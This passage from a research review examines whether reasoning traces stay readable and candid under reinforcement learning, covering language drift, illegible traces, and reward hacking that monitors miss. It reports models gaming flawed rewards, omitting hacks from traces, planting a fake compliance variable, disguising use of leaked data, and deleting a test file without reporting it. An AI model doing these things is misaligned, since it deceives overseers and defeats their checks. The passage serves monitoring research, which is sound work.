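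Li and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. At the start, 25% of its responses mixed languages, and those scored 0.438 on average, compared with 0.281 for the rest. By step 1,800, every response was mixed. This fits the growth rule described earlier, in which a habit spreads when its rollouts score above average, but the evidence is thin. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that some checkpoints had as few as 64 responses, and at step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher. Switching languages also may not have caused the higher scores of the mixed responses.

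### Whether mixing helps the reasoning

A more direct test is to stop the model from switching languages. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking every token from the unwanted language as the model wrote. Allowing only Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on the Chinese version of the MATH problems, but raised it on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination.

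The two results are compatible if the model reasons better about some problems in one language than in the other. The MATH problems were originally in English and the Gaokao problems in Chinese, and the model had probably seen more worked solutions to each kind of problem in its original language. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens may disrupt a model that has learned to use them. The 5.6 points may therefore overstate what a model trained to stay in Chinese would lose.

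They then compared the final answer with and without each individual switch. On the Gaokao problems, about 76% of the switches made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 10% did the reverse. These figures include switches that the researchers forced. Changing any word early in a long trace can change the rest of it, so some of the 14% and the 10% is probably chance. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would show how much is chance. A small classifier trained to predict which switches help raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH and 2.92 on the Gaokao, though the gains varied a lot between test splits.

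Results for other languages also suggest that the choice of language matters more than the mixing. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models distilled from R1 and restricted each trace to particular scripts. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, models were least accurate when they had to reason in the script of the question. Requiring Latin script instead raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from alternating between languages.

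The same study found more mixing on harder problems. It measured mixing by the entropy of the languages in a trace, which is zero when the trace uses only one language. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Final answers mostly stayed in the user's language, as you would expect when developers and graders look mainly at the answer.

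Models can learn to mix languages from example traces as well as from reinforcement learning. The distilled models learned to reason by imitating R1's output, and on the logic puzzles they mixed languages more than the models they started from. For the 70-billion-parameter model, average entropy was 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the original Llama. Example traces spread the word "wait" in the same way.

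In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) present the largest comparison of different kinds of language switching. They collected 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned variants, in seven languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. They used a statistical model to estimate how features of each response related to the chance of a correct answer, allowing for differences between models, languages and questions.

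| Feature of the response | Change in log-odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Trace mainly in English, not the prompt's language | +0.65 |
| Switch between the prompt and the trace | +0.30 |
| More even balance of languages | +0.24 |
| More accurate word meanings in switches | +0.20 |
| Switch between the trace and the answer | +0.11 |
| More fluent switching | −0.08 |
| More frequent switching from word to word | −0.15 |

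The estimated odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high when the trace was mainly in English. Constant switching between languages within a trace was associated with wrong answers, while a single switch at the start was associated with correct ones. In an earlier set of about 7,000 traces, switching frequency was not significantly related to accuracy.

These are associations, and a model that is struggling may both switch more and fail more. Lin and Jurgens also tested an intervention, fine-tuning the models to translate ordinary sentences into English with no reasoning traces in the data. Accuracy in the four languages with the least training data rose by 2.26 points. Much of the useful switching was translation of the question into a language the model handled better, so practice at translation may have helped in the same way.

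### When outcome reward removes the user's language

If a model reasons better in English, outcome reward should push it toward English whatever language the user speaks, and several experiments have found this shift. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a model trained with plain GRPO on Korean school mathematics ended up writing 0.3% of its words in Korean. Language-consistency rewards and another remedy raised the share to 82–88%. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing the language reward from its training method improved accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English.

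An English-speaking monitor can read such a trace, but the person who asked the question in Korean may not be able to, so developers have tried several ways of rewarding models for reasoning in the user's language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them on Qwen3-4B-Base. The figures below are averages across French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai on a set of competition mathematics problems.

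| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning steps in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.9% | 1.0% |
| Plus a bonus if the whole response passes a language detector | 26.8% | 93.3% |
| M-Thinker, the method from *Think Natively* | 35.2% | 86.4% |
| Progressive code-switching | 33.0% | 97.5% |

The simple bonus lowered accuracy by about six points. Progressive code-switching avoided that loss by changing the language gradually. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on English traces with 30% of the steps translated. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer then earned a small bonus if enough of its steps were in the user's language. The required share started at 10% and rose toward 95% as the model learned to meet it. When the researchers dropped this schedule and instead increased the bonus with every additional step in the user's language, the model switched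 sooner but was less accurate.

Not all of the improvement is due to the schedule, because the methods started from different example traces. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, the gradual method lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 1.8 points, and the simple bonus lowered it by more than eight. Still, much of the accuracy loss seems to depend on how developers apply the language reward.

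M-Thinker achieves high accuracy, but its traces can mix languages in ways that its language score partly hides. Its training combines a response-level language check with a reward from a stronger model for reasoning that matches an English solution. In Wang and colleagues' reproduction, the trained model learned to satisfy both without really reasoning in the user's language. It wrote poor text full of Chinese and English words, with enough of the target language to pass the detector. One Thai trace contained strings of repeated fragments between English phrases and formulas.

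The researchers counted only responses that were both correct and sufficiently consistent in language. When they raised the required share of steps in the user's language from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's score fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while the score for progressive code-switching fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. A crude language reward can therefore make a trace harder to read than no language reward, since the model trained only on correct answers at least wrote in English.

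### Text that nobody can read

Someone who knows both languages can usually understand a mixed-language trace, but some reasoning models also write passages that make no sense in any language. During an evaluation, the research organisation METR found a trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 that included the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" shortly before the model moved on to its final code.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) measured the legibility of reasoning traces from 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their traces, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. Traces from Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more legible. Among similarly trained models, larger ones tended to produce less legible traces. Traces were also less legible on harder questions,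 so a monitor would have the most trouble where models are most likely to need written reasoning.

Jose also tested whether the models needed the unreadable text. Truncating traces at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, so the text probably wasn't all waste. This doesn't show that the strange words carried information, because truncation also leaves the model fewer tokens over which to compute, and those tokens may help even if their wording doesn't matter. Replacing each unreadable passage with neutral filler of the same length would separate these explanations. If accuracy didn't fall, the model had needed only the extra computation, whereas a drop as large as the one from truncation would mean the particular words probably mattered.

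Jose discusses three possible causes. The text might be steganography, a hidden code that carries information the reader can't see. It might consist of vestigial tokens, which training once reinforced and never removed, like the useless phrases in the eight-rollout example. Or it might be some other artefact of training. Claude's traces are more legible, which suggests that illegible traces aren't inevitable in capable models, but this doesn't show which of Anthropic's training choices made the difference.

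### A theory of language drift

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives the most formal account of the problem. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, is another name for the outcome-based training described here. The paper examines whether outcome reward alone can cause drift, and whether developers can prevent it without making the model worse.

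They treat a model $\pi$ as a probability distribution over pairs, each consisting of a trace $z$ and an answer $y$, given a question $x$. A second distribution, $P$, describes what people would write. Language drift is the average KL divergence between the two:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it becomes large when people often write something to which the model gives very little probability. Nobody can compute $P$, but proofs can treat it as a fixed unknown. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems:

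1. **Outcome reward permits unlimited drift.** A model's drift can grow without limit while its expected reward never falls.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning has a limit.** If a model keeps fitting its example texts at least as well as it did at the start, its drift stays below some finite bound.
3. **Limiting drift limits reward.** For any cap on drift, a looser cap exists that allows a higher expected reward.

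To prove the first, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always gives the best answer, but only after writing the trace that people would be least likely to write. Blending more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, while drift grows without limit. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only that outcome reward allows this drift, not that training will produce it, and they cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model.

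The second theorem offers limited protection. The bound depends on how far the example texts differ from human writing, and it could be very large for long traces. It also holds for almost any examples, including unreadable ones, so a model fine-tuned on illegible traces stays within a finite distance of human language but is still illegible.

### Three small models

Sullivan and Koller suggest that, in practice, drift accompanies new behaviour. If the base model can already solve a task, reinforcement learning only has to make its existing solutions more common, and the language stays the same. But if the model has to discover a new way of solving the task, its language may change too, because nothing rewards keeping the original language.

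They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with written solutions, using Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They chose these base models because simple problems would be hard for them. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning, using different random seeds, and five times with supervised fine-tuning, for 30 runs in total.

The legibility test cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then predicted the final answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question. A prediction counted if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer was wrong. A second test, self-legibility, used models from the other seeds as readers to see whether separate runs developed the same habits.

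| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model could already answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Self-legibility difference, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
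| Self-legibility difference, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

A negative difference means that traces from reinforcement learning were less legible than traces from fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma both show this, even between versions with similar accuracy, but Qwen doesn't. Qwen already solved many of the problems but then made up more questions and answered those too, so the grader read the answer to a different question. Sullivan and Koller attribute about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement to learning to stop after answering the original problem.

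The differences are much milder than in the GPT-5 example. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. Llama's trace after reinforcement learning includes "The total cost of the dog is $100" and applies the discount to the dog, but ends with the correct cost of the grooming, $70. A Gemma trace repeats "Chicken sausages are 38" before solving its problem, but a person can still follow both traces.

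The pattern fits the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning but didn't report how legible the base models' traces were. Llama's traces may have been just as hard to follow before training, in which case fine-tuning improved them and reinforcement learning didn't change them. The fine-tuned models also learned from GSM8K's standard solutions. The small models used as readers had probably seen many texts in that style, so they may have predicted those traces more easily because the style was familiar.

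Similar doubts apply to self-legibility. Sullivan and Koller take it as evidence that each reinforcement-learning run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same data might be a poor monitor. But five copies fine-tuned on the same solutions should understand each other well, so they are a demanding comparison. The task was also familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen. Training a single model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and testing its legibility before and after, would isolate the effect of novelty much better.

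### Does readable reasoning have to cost accuracy?

The third theorem has the most serious implication. If it applies to readability, developers will have to accept less legible traces to get more capable models. Sullivan and Koller draw this conclusion for frontier models.

The proof starts with the highest-reward model, which always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model assigns zero probability to some things people write, and its drift is infinite. Blending a little of the highest-reward model into the best model allowed under some cap on drift raises the reward. Since the capped model was already the best one allowed, the blend must exceed the cap.

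Nothing in this argument concerns the wording of the trace. The measure covers trace and answer together, so a change in the answers alone can count as drift. Suppose everyone, human or model, writes exactly the same trace for a question, and people then give the correct answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If a model is wrong only 1% of the time, its drift is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.99} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.01} \approx 1.18 \text{ nats}$$

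If the model becomes accurate enough to be wrong only 0.1% of the time, drift rises to 2.09 nats, even though the wording of the trace hasn't changed.

Drift can also be low when much of a model's text is plainly unreadable. A model that wrote like a person half the time and produced gibberish the other half would have a drift of only about 0.69 nats, because it would still give every human text half its usual probability. That is lower than the drift of the readable model that errs 1% of the time. The first theorem's proof has a related weakness, because it works just as well if the imagined model always writes the single most natural human trace. Never writing any other trace also makes drift infinite. Outcome reward does allow unreadable traces, but for the simpler reason that the reward doesn't depend on the trace.

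Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection about answers with the example of a task so hard that people mostly write wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. If a model became accurate without changing its traces, it would write wrong reasoning followed by right answers. Sullivan and Koller consider this drift because the traces would no longer mean what they used to, even though the words are the same.

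That fairly describes one way a trace can mislead. If the working arrives at 12 and the model answers 15, a monitor that relies on the working will be wrong about what the model will do. But the reply doesn't cover the example above if the shared trace is sound and people merely slip when they state the result. It also leaves out the most obvious way to improve, which is to write correct reasoning more often. Suppose people write sound working 5% of the time and flawed working otherwise, each followed by the answer it implies. A model that writes sound working 99% of the time has a drift of about 4.2 nats, although a person might have written any of its traces.

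Reversing the divergence gives a measure closer to what a reader cares about. It asks how unlikely the model's text would be as human writing, and leaves out human texts that the model never produces. Imagine collecting everything people would write in response to a question, discarding whatever ends in a wrong answer, and training a model to write only what is left. It would always be right. Under Sullivan and Koller's definition its drift would be infinite. Under the reversed one, it would be

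$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of human attempts that succeed. That is 0.51 nats if people succeed 60% of the time and 6.9 nats if they succeed once in a thousand attempts. Even at one success in a billion it is only 20.7 nats, or about 0.002 per token over a 10,000-token trace. With this measure, a finite cap can allow a perfect score, so the third theorem no longer holds.

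Rewarding readability may still reduce performance in practice. Training may not find the rare human-like solution, or a private shorthand may fit more reasoning into a limited number of tokens. In the experiments so far, the performance loss from a language reward varied with the method and was sometimes small. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's slight loss as consistent with their theorem, but it is equally consistent with an ordinary trade-off between two terms in a reward. They plan to test the theorem experimentally but haven't yet done so. The most useful test would reward legibility in a large model on problems it can't yet solve, since Jose found the least readable traces on the hardest questions.

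## Whether models mention reward hacking when only the outcome is scored

A reasoning trace can be easy to read and still omit that the model is cheating. The evidence indicates that a flawed task reward is enough to cause this, at least for hacks that take little planning. Developers therefore can't ensure candid traces just by leaving misbehaviour unpenalised in both the answer and the trace, even though the model would then lose no reward by mentioning a hack.

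### Paired rewards

Yan and Hewitt provide the most controlled evidence. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward that matches the instructions and a flawed reward that conflicts with them.

- For the word-limit task, the model has to answer a request in at most a set number of words. The flawed reward pays only for answers that exceed the limit.
- For the judging task, the model divides a score of 1 between two responses that human raters liked equally, one by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude. The true reward favours an even split, and the flawed one favours giving 0.9 to Gemini.
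- For the coding task, described earlier, each problem has ten tests. The true reward requires passing all ten, and the flawed one requires a mix of passes and failures.

They trained three open-weight models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano) on each flawed reward, and a control copy of each model on the true reward. Both copies saw the same prompts, so a consistent difference between their traces must come from the reward. Neither reward scored the trace. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the instructions and the trace, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

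| Task | Hacking after training on the true reward | Hacking after training on the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judging | 0% | 98% |
| Coding | 14% | 62% |
| Average | 5% | 87% |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking rollouts. The control models' 14% hack rate on coding is probably due to ordinary bugs, because any program that passes some tests and fails others counts as a hack here.

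On the word-limit task, the models' traces were mostly about staying within the limit, yet their answers could be three times too long. Training with GRPO can produce this combination. Suppose all eight traces in a group contain a plan to respect the limit, but one answer exceeds it anyway. That rollout has an advantage of +0.875, and the other seven have −0.125 each. Because the plan appears in all eight, its average advantage is zero and the update doesn't discourage it. Whatever made the one answer longer, such as an extra section, becomes more common.

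The traces still affected the answers. Yan and Hewitt gave the traces to the original models, which had never trained on the flawed reward, and the answers those models wrote exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time. The traces listed so many topics that the answers tended to be long, whatever the traces said about the limit. A careful reader could use the list as a clue, and GPT-5.6 Luna caught some of these cases that a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, missed.

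The stronger monitor was no better on the judging task, where the traces rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. On coding, the result depended on the random seed. In some runs the gpt-oss models drafted the faulty program in the trace, where the monitor could check it, but in others the trace shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt to test whether the conflict between the instructions and the reward caused the poor monitoring. Detection got worse for two of the models and better for gpt-oss-120b, which listed more topics, so monitoring can be poor without the conflict. But without a stated limit, a long answer breaks no instruction, so this version tests whether a trace reveals the reward rather than cheating.

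### Training with a description of the reward

Yan and Hewitt noticed that the models mostly discussed what was in their prompts, so their remedy, reward description training, puts a description of the reward in the prompt. Developers can use it without knowing the flaw in advance.

1. Train the model on the reward as usual, and every ten steps save its answers to 50 held-out questions along with their scores.
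2. Choose the five questions with the most varied scores, show the answers and scores to another language model, and ask it for eight guesses at what the reward favours.
3. Put each guess in the original model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Start training again from the original model, with the chosen description in the prompt for half of the rollouts in each group. Reinforce the high-scoring rollouts as responses to the prompt *without* the description, so that the model learns to state the objective unprompted.

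Only half of the prompts include the description, because nearly every trace written with it mentions the reward. If every prompt included it, those mentions would appear in good and bad rollouts alike, and training would not favour them. With the description in only half of the prompts, traces that mention the reward can be compared with traces that don't.

The guesses could be very accurate, such as "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit" for the word-limit task. After training on the coding task, a trace might include "We need to produce buggy solution". The share of hacking rollouts that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%.

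A monitor that flagged everything would also catch every hack, so the paper's two main scores penalise false alarms. The simpler one, the reward-intent score, is

$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{flawed reward}) \times P(\text{no flag}\mid\text{true reward})$$

One score measures how well the monitor identifies the reward a model was trained on. The intervention score measures how well the monitor identifies the rollouts that hack, corrected for failures that the control model also produces. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

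| Task | Intervention score, before and after | Reward-intent score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| Average | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The average gains are 24 and 42 percentage points. The gains differ most on coding because a program that fails every test gets nothing under the flawed reward and doesn't count as a hack. If the model openly plans a buggy program in its trace and the program then fails every test, the flag counts as a false alarm in the intervention score.

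Some of the false alarms pointed to a real problem. On the judging task, the description of the *true* reward called for a result "as close as possible to an exact tie", regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged control models that wrote this in their traces. Every pair in the training data was a tie, so the true reward also trained the model to ignore the responses.

The method depends on guessing the reward correctly. In Nemotron's control run on coding, the chosen description was that the reward favoured programs resembling a reference solution, but the reward only checked whether programs passed the tests. A model trained on such a description would learn to state a false objective. If the description is accurate, developers can read it and fix the reward before the second training run. Training the model to state the objective is more useful when they can't fix the reward, or when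 they need to know which rollouts contain reward hacking.

### Easy hacks and hacks that need planning

Anthropic had reported similar omissions in 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models mentioned their use of hints in well under 20% of cases, and outcome-based reinforcement learning raised this rate at first but it soon plateaued.

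Chen and colleagues also trained models in environments that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, even though no monitor had penalised them for mentioning it. The hint was in the prompt each time, so models can leave a hack unmentioned even when the prompt contains text they could refer to.

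Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, found that a model does sometimes mention its reward hacks. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in three environments with hacks simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. In one, the model was rewarded for agreeing with a user's delusional idea, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The model mentioned the hacks inconsistently and usually in passing. The judge that counted these mentions agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels, which makes this better evidence than most.

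For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll had a second language model rewrite the model's system prompt to raise the same reward, instead of changing the model's weights. The resulting prompts described the hacks in detail. Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for hacking strategies in most of these runs, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, although they report that prompts were easier to monitor even without that request. The difference makes sense because a prompt can change behaviour only through its words, while reinforcement learning can change the weights without changing what the model writes in its reasoning.

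*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often state their intent to hack when the hack requires exploration and several steps of reasoning, and frequently leave it out when the hack is more direct. This fits the reward view, which predicts that traces tend to be more informative when a hack needs written planning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found that many traces explicitly justified the exploit. It also found much more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks, so heavy outcome-based training can increase hacking while some traces still mention it.

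How long this will protect monitoring depends on which hacks are easy for models, and that changes as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini to find known exploits in several test environments without writing any reasoning, and they almost always could. These models wouldn't usually use the exploits, but a model that can find one without written reasoning doesn't need the trace to carry it out.

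### How a KL penalty can suppress the plan

The same institute found that one common part of the training objective can make models less likely to mention reward hacking. In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The environment had three loopholes, including returning an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. The system prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but the reward depended on passing the tests, and the models learned to cheat.

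Two early runs differed only in whether they used a KL penalty. The model trained with the penalty wrote traces about solving the problem and then submitted a hack, while the one trained without it planned its hacks openly in its traces. UK AISI calls a trace unfaithful when it doesn't match the output, which also covers the less worrying case of a model that considers a hack and then solves the problem honestly.

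Two runs are weak evidence for any cause, because reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, and Yan and Hewitt's coding traces went from full drafts to "Output code" with no change in settings. UK AISI therefore repeated the comparison with three seeds on Olmo-3-32B, and traces were consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of traces were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all were with it. The penalty now appears to make traces less faithful in this environment, though it clearly isn't the only cause of unfaithfulness.

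The proposed mechanism starts from what the penalty measures. For a trace $z$ and an answer $y$ to a question $q$, the model's departure from the reference model splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z,y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid q)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid q)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid z,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid z,q)}$$

The reference model normally writes about solving the problem, so it gives an open plan to cheat a low probability, which makes the first term large. A trace of ordinary problem-solving keeps that term small, but it makes the hack that follows less likely under the reference model, which makes the second term larger. If the open plan would raise the first term by more than leaving it out raises the second, the penalty favours hacking without mentioning it. Both kinds of rollout pass the tests and earn the same reward,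 so a small difference in the penalty can determine which kind training favours. In these runs the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss.

UK AISI checked this by comparing traces and by changing the penalty. Traces from the unfaithful model stayed much closer to the reference model than those of a model trained to be faithful. When the penalty applied only to the code, the rate of unfaithful traces fell by about half. A drop is expected under the mechanism, since the plan is no longer penalised, but the remaining unfaithful traces need another explanation. One possibility is that the starting model has a strong habit of writing earnest solutions. Another is that the same three hacks worked on every problem, so the model could memorise them and didn't need to think about them.

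The finding complicates the case for using a KL penalty to keep traces readable. A penalty that keeps a trace close to ordinary text also keeps it close to what a model that isn't cheating would write. Developers who say they put no pressure on the trace should therefore disclose whether they use a KL penalty, as UK AISI recommends. On-policy distillation, which Reflection used for Beam, may put similar pressure on the trace.

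Removing the KL penalty wouldn't guarantee that models mention reward hacking. Yan and Hewitt's objective had no KL term, and their models still rarely mentioned the hack. Their results may differ from UK AISI's partly because of the prompts. UK AISI's system prompt described the hacks, which gave the model something to discuss, while Yan and Hewitt's prompts didn't describe the flawed reward.

Models that planned their hacks openly showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests as those that hacked silently. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons about cheating may learn a more general lesson from it than one that memorises a trick. If so, models that hack silently may be less dangerous in other settings, even though they are harder to monitor.

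### Omission, mistake or concealment

A model may leave a hack out of its trace because nothing inside it represents the behaviour as a hack. In the word-limit task, training could have made answers longer without giving the model any information that they were too long, so it would have had nothing to disclose. But researchers often describe silent hacking as if the model were hiding something. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), for example, defines implicit reward hacking as exploiting a shortcut while producing a plausible trace that "conceals the exploit".

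At least three different things can produce a misleading trace:

- **Omission.** The model represents the fact that its answer defeats the task, but the trace doesn't mention it, because nothing in training made a mention useful.
- **Mistaken self-description.** The trace describes the answer wrongly, and the model has no more accurate representation of it. It may treat an exploit as a legitimate solution.
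- **Concealment.** The model represents both the hack and the likelihood that a reader would object, and the second of these causes it to leave the hack out.

Omission, concealment and mistaken self-description can all count as obfuscation in the sense used here, which doesn't require intent, but they call for different remedies. Better tools for reading activations could expose omission or concealment, but not a fact that the model doesn't represent. Someone has to check the answer to catch mistaken self-description.

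The trace alone can't settle which one has occurred. Several tests could help:

| Test | Omission | Mistaken self-description | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model later whether the answer does the task | It says no | It says yes | It may say either |
| Look for a representation of failure while it writes | Present | Absent | Present |
| Convince it that nobody will read the trace | Little change | Little change | More mentions of the hack |
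| Suppress its internal representation of being watched | Little change | Little change | More mentions of the hack |

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closest to running the first two. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with much the same three loopholes as UK AISI's. At each stage of training, they asked the model directly whether a submitted program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass the tests without solving the task. They compared these answers with what appeared in the traces. About a third of the exploit knowledge that the model showed in its answers was missing from the traces.

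The model's assessment of the hacks also changed during training. At step 40, its reasoning described hacked programs from a fixed set as correct in 82% of cases. By step 200 that had fallen to 14%, and in 74% it acknowledged that the output was wrong. In one trace from step 40, the model described an object that equals everything as a way of "ensuring equality with the target". At step 140 it wrote that this was "not solving the problem" but would pass the tests. A misleading trace early in training may therefore reflect a mistake, while a later trace that doesn't mention the same hack is more likely to leave out a problem the model can identify.

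Asking a model how a program might pass the tests without solving the task may also lead it to find a loophole it hadn't considered while writing the program. Beigi and colleagues recorded activations during these questions too, so the activations may also reflect knowledge the model gained only after being asked. They also found that recognising an exploit and using it are separate. When they switched to a correct reward, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's score on the questions barely changed.

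Their best evidence that this knowledge matters is that removing the activation directions associated with it reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. The removal also caused more ordinary failures under the flawed tests, so the directions probably encode more than knowledge of exploits. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that information researchers can decode from activations need not cause the behaviour, so activations are weaker evidence without an intervention.

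Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the most suggestive cases of possible concealment. In one, the task prohibited macros, but the model used them and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. Its text contained no reasoning about a grader, but a tool that translates activations into short descriptions produced phrases such as "compliance marker" and "possibly to cheat detection". The variable is hard to explain except as a false signal to a person or program checking the script, so the case that the output was deceptive is fairly strong. The case is weaker for the trace, because the model may have left out the grader without considering who might read the trace. Anthropic didn't test whether the internal representation behind those phrases affected what the model wrote.

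A second case from the system card shows that a model can be candid in its trace while deceiving the reader of its answer. A database search accidentally returned the answer to the task from records the model had been told not to read. The model submitted the leaked figure but widened its uncertainty range, reasoning in the trace that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A monitor that read the trace would have caught this easily.

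In a third case, the model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one, and didn't mention the deletion in its final report. The activation tool returned phrases about being penalised for deleting tests, so the model may also have represented the excuse as weak, even though it reads like a mistaken description of the model's own action. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) calls such text motivated reasoning and finds that reinforcement learning can produce it. A strong enough monitor could recognise it in a smaller model, but less capable monitors were less accurate, so it may be hard to detect in the most capable models.

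For Yan and Hewitt's models, omission and mistaken self-description are both more plausible than concealment. Nothing in their training rewarded hiding the hack, and the models readily stated the flawed objective once training made that useful. Their doing so doesn't show that they had already represented the objective, because the description gave it to them.

A simple follow-up would test whether the model failed to notice that it had exceeded the word limit or noticed and didn't mention it. Researchers could show each model its own overlong answer and ask whether it meets the limit, then ask the control copy the same question. If the control noticed the excess and the hacking model didn't, flawed training would have damaged the model's ability to judge its own work. If both noticed, the hacking model could recognise the problem, and it would be more likely that it had chosen not to mention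 it. Researchers would need to record the model's activations as it passed the limit to find out whether it recognised the problem while writing.

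## How penalising the answer changes the reasoning

Yan and Hewitt's models left their hacks out of the trace although they were not penalised for mentioning them. Developers who see a model misbehave will usually want to add a penalty, and must choose which text to apply it to. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising the trace can produce a model that keeps misbehaving but stops writing about it, and suggested penalising only the output. The hope is that a model will keep writing openly in its trace if nothing it writes there lowers its reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the trace as "a private space" where the model can think whatever it wants.

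Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that the trace is less private than this suggests. In their experiments, a penalty that never saw the trace still removed the penalised content from it. They explain this spillover by two mechanisms:

- **Parametric spillover.** The same weights write the trace and the answer, so a habit learned for the answer can carry over to the trace.
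- **Conditional spillover.** The model writes the answer after the trace and under its influence. A safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces the two together.

Korbak and colleagues had already warned about shared weights. Conditional spillover is less obvious, because it would occur even if the reasoning and the answer came from models with different weights.

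### How the penalty reaches the trace

Suppose the reward has two parts, a task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ and an output penalty $r_{\text{pen}}$, which is zero or negative. Both depend only on the answer. In the comments on an earlier research note, the researchers wrote the update for a single rollout roughly as

$$\Delta\theta \propto (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}})\,(g_z + g_y)$$

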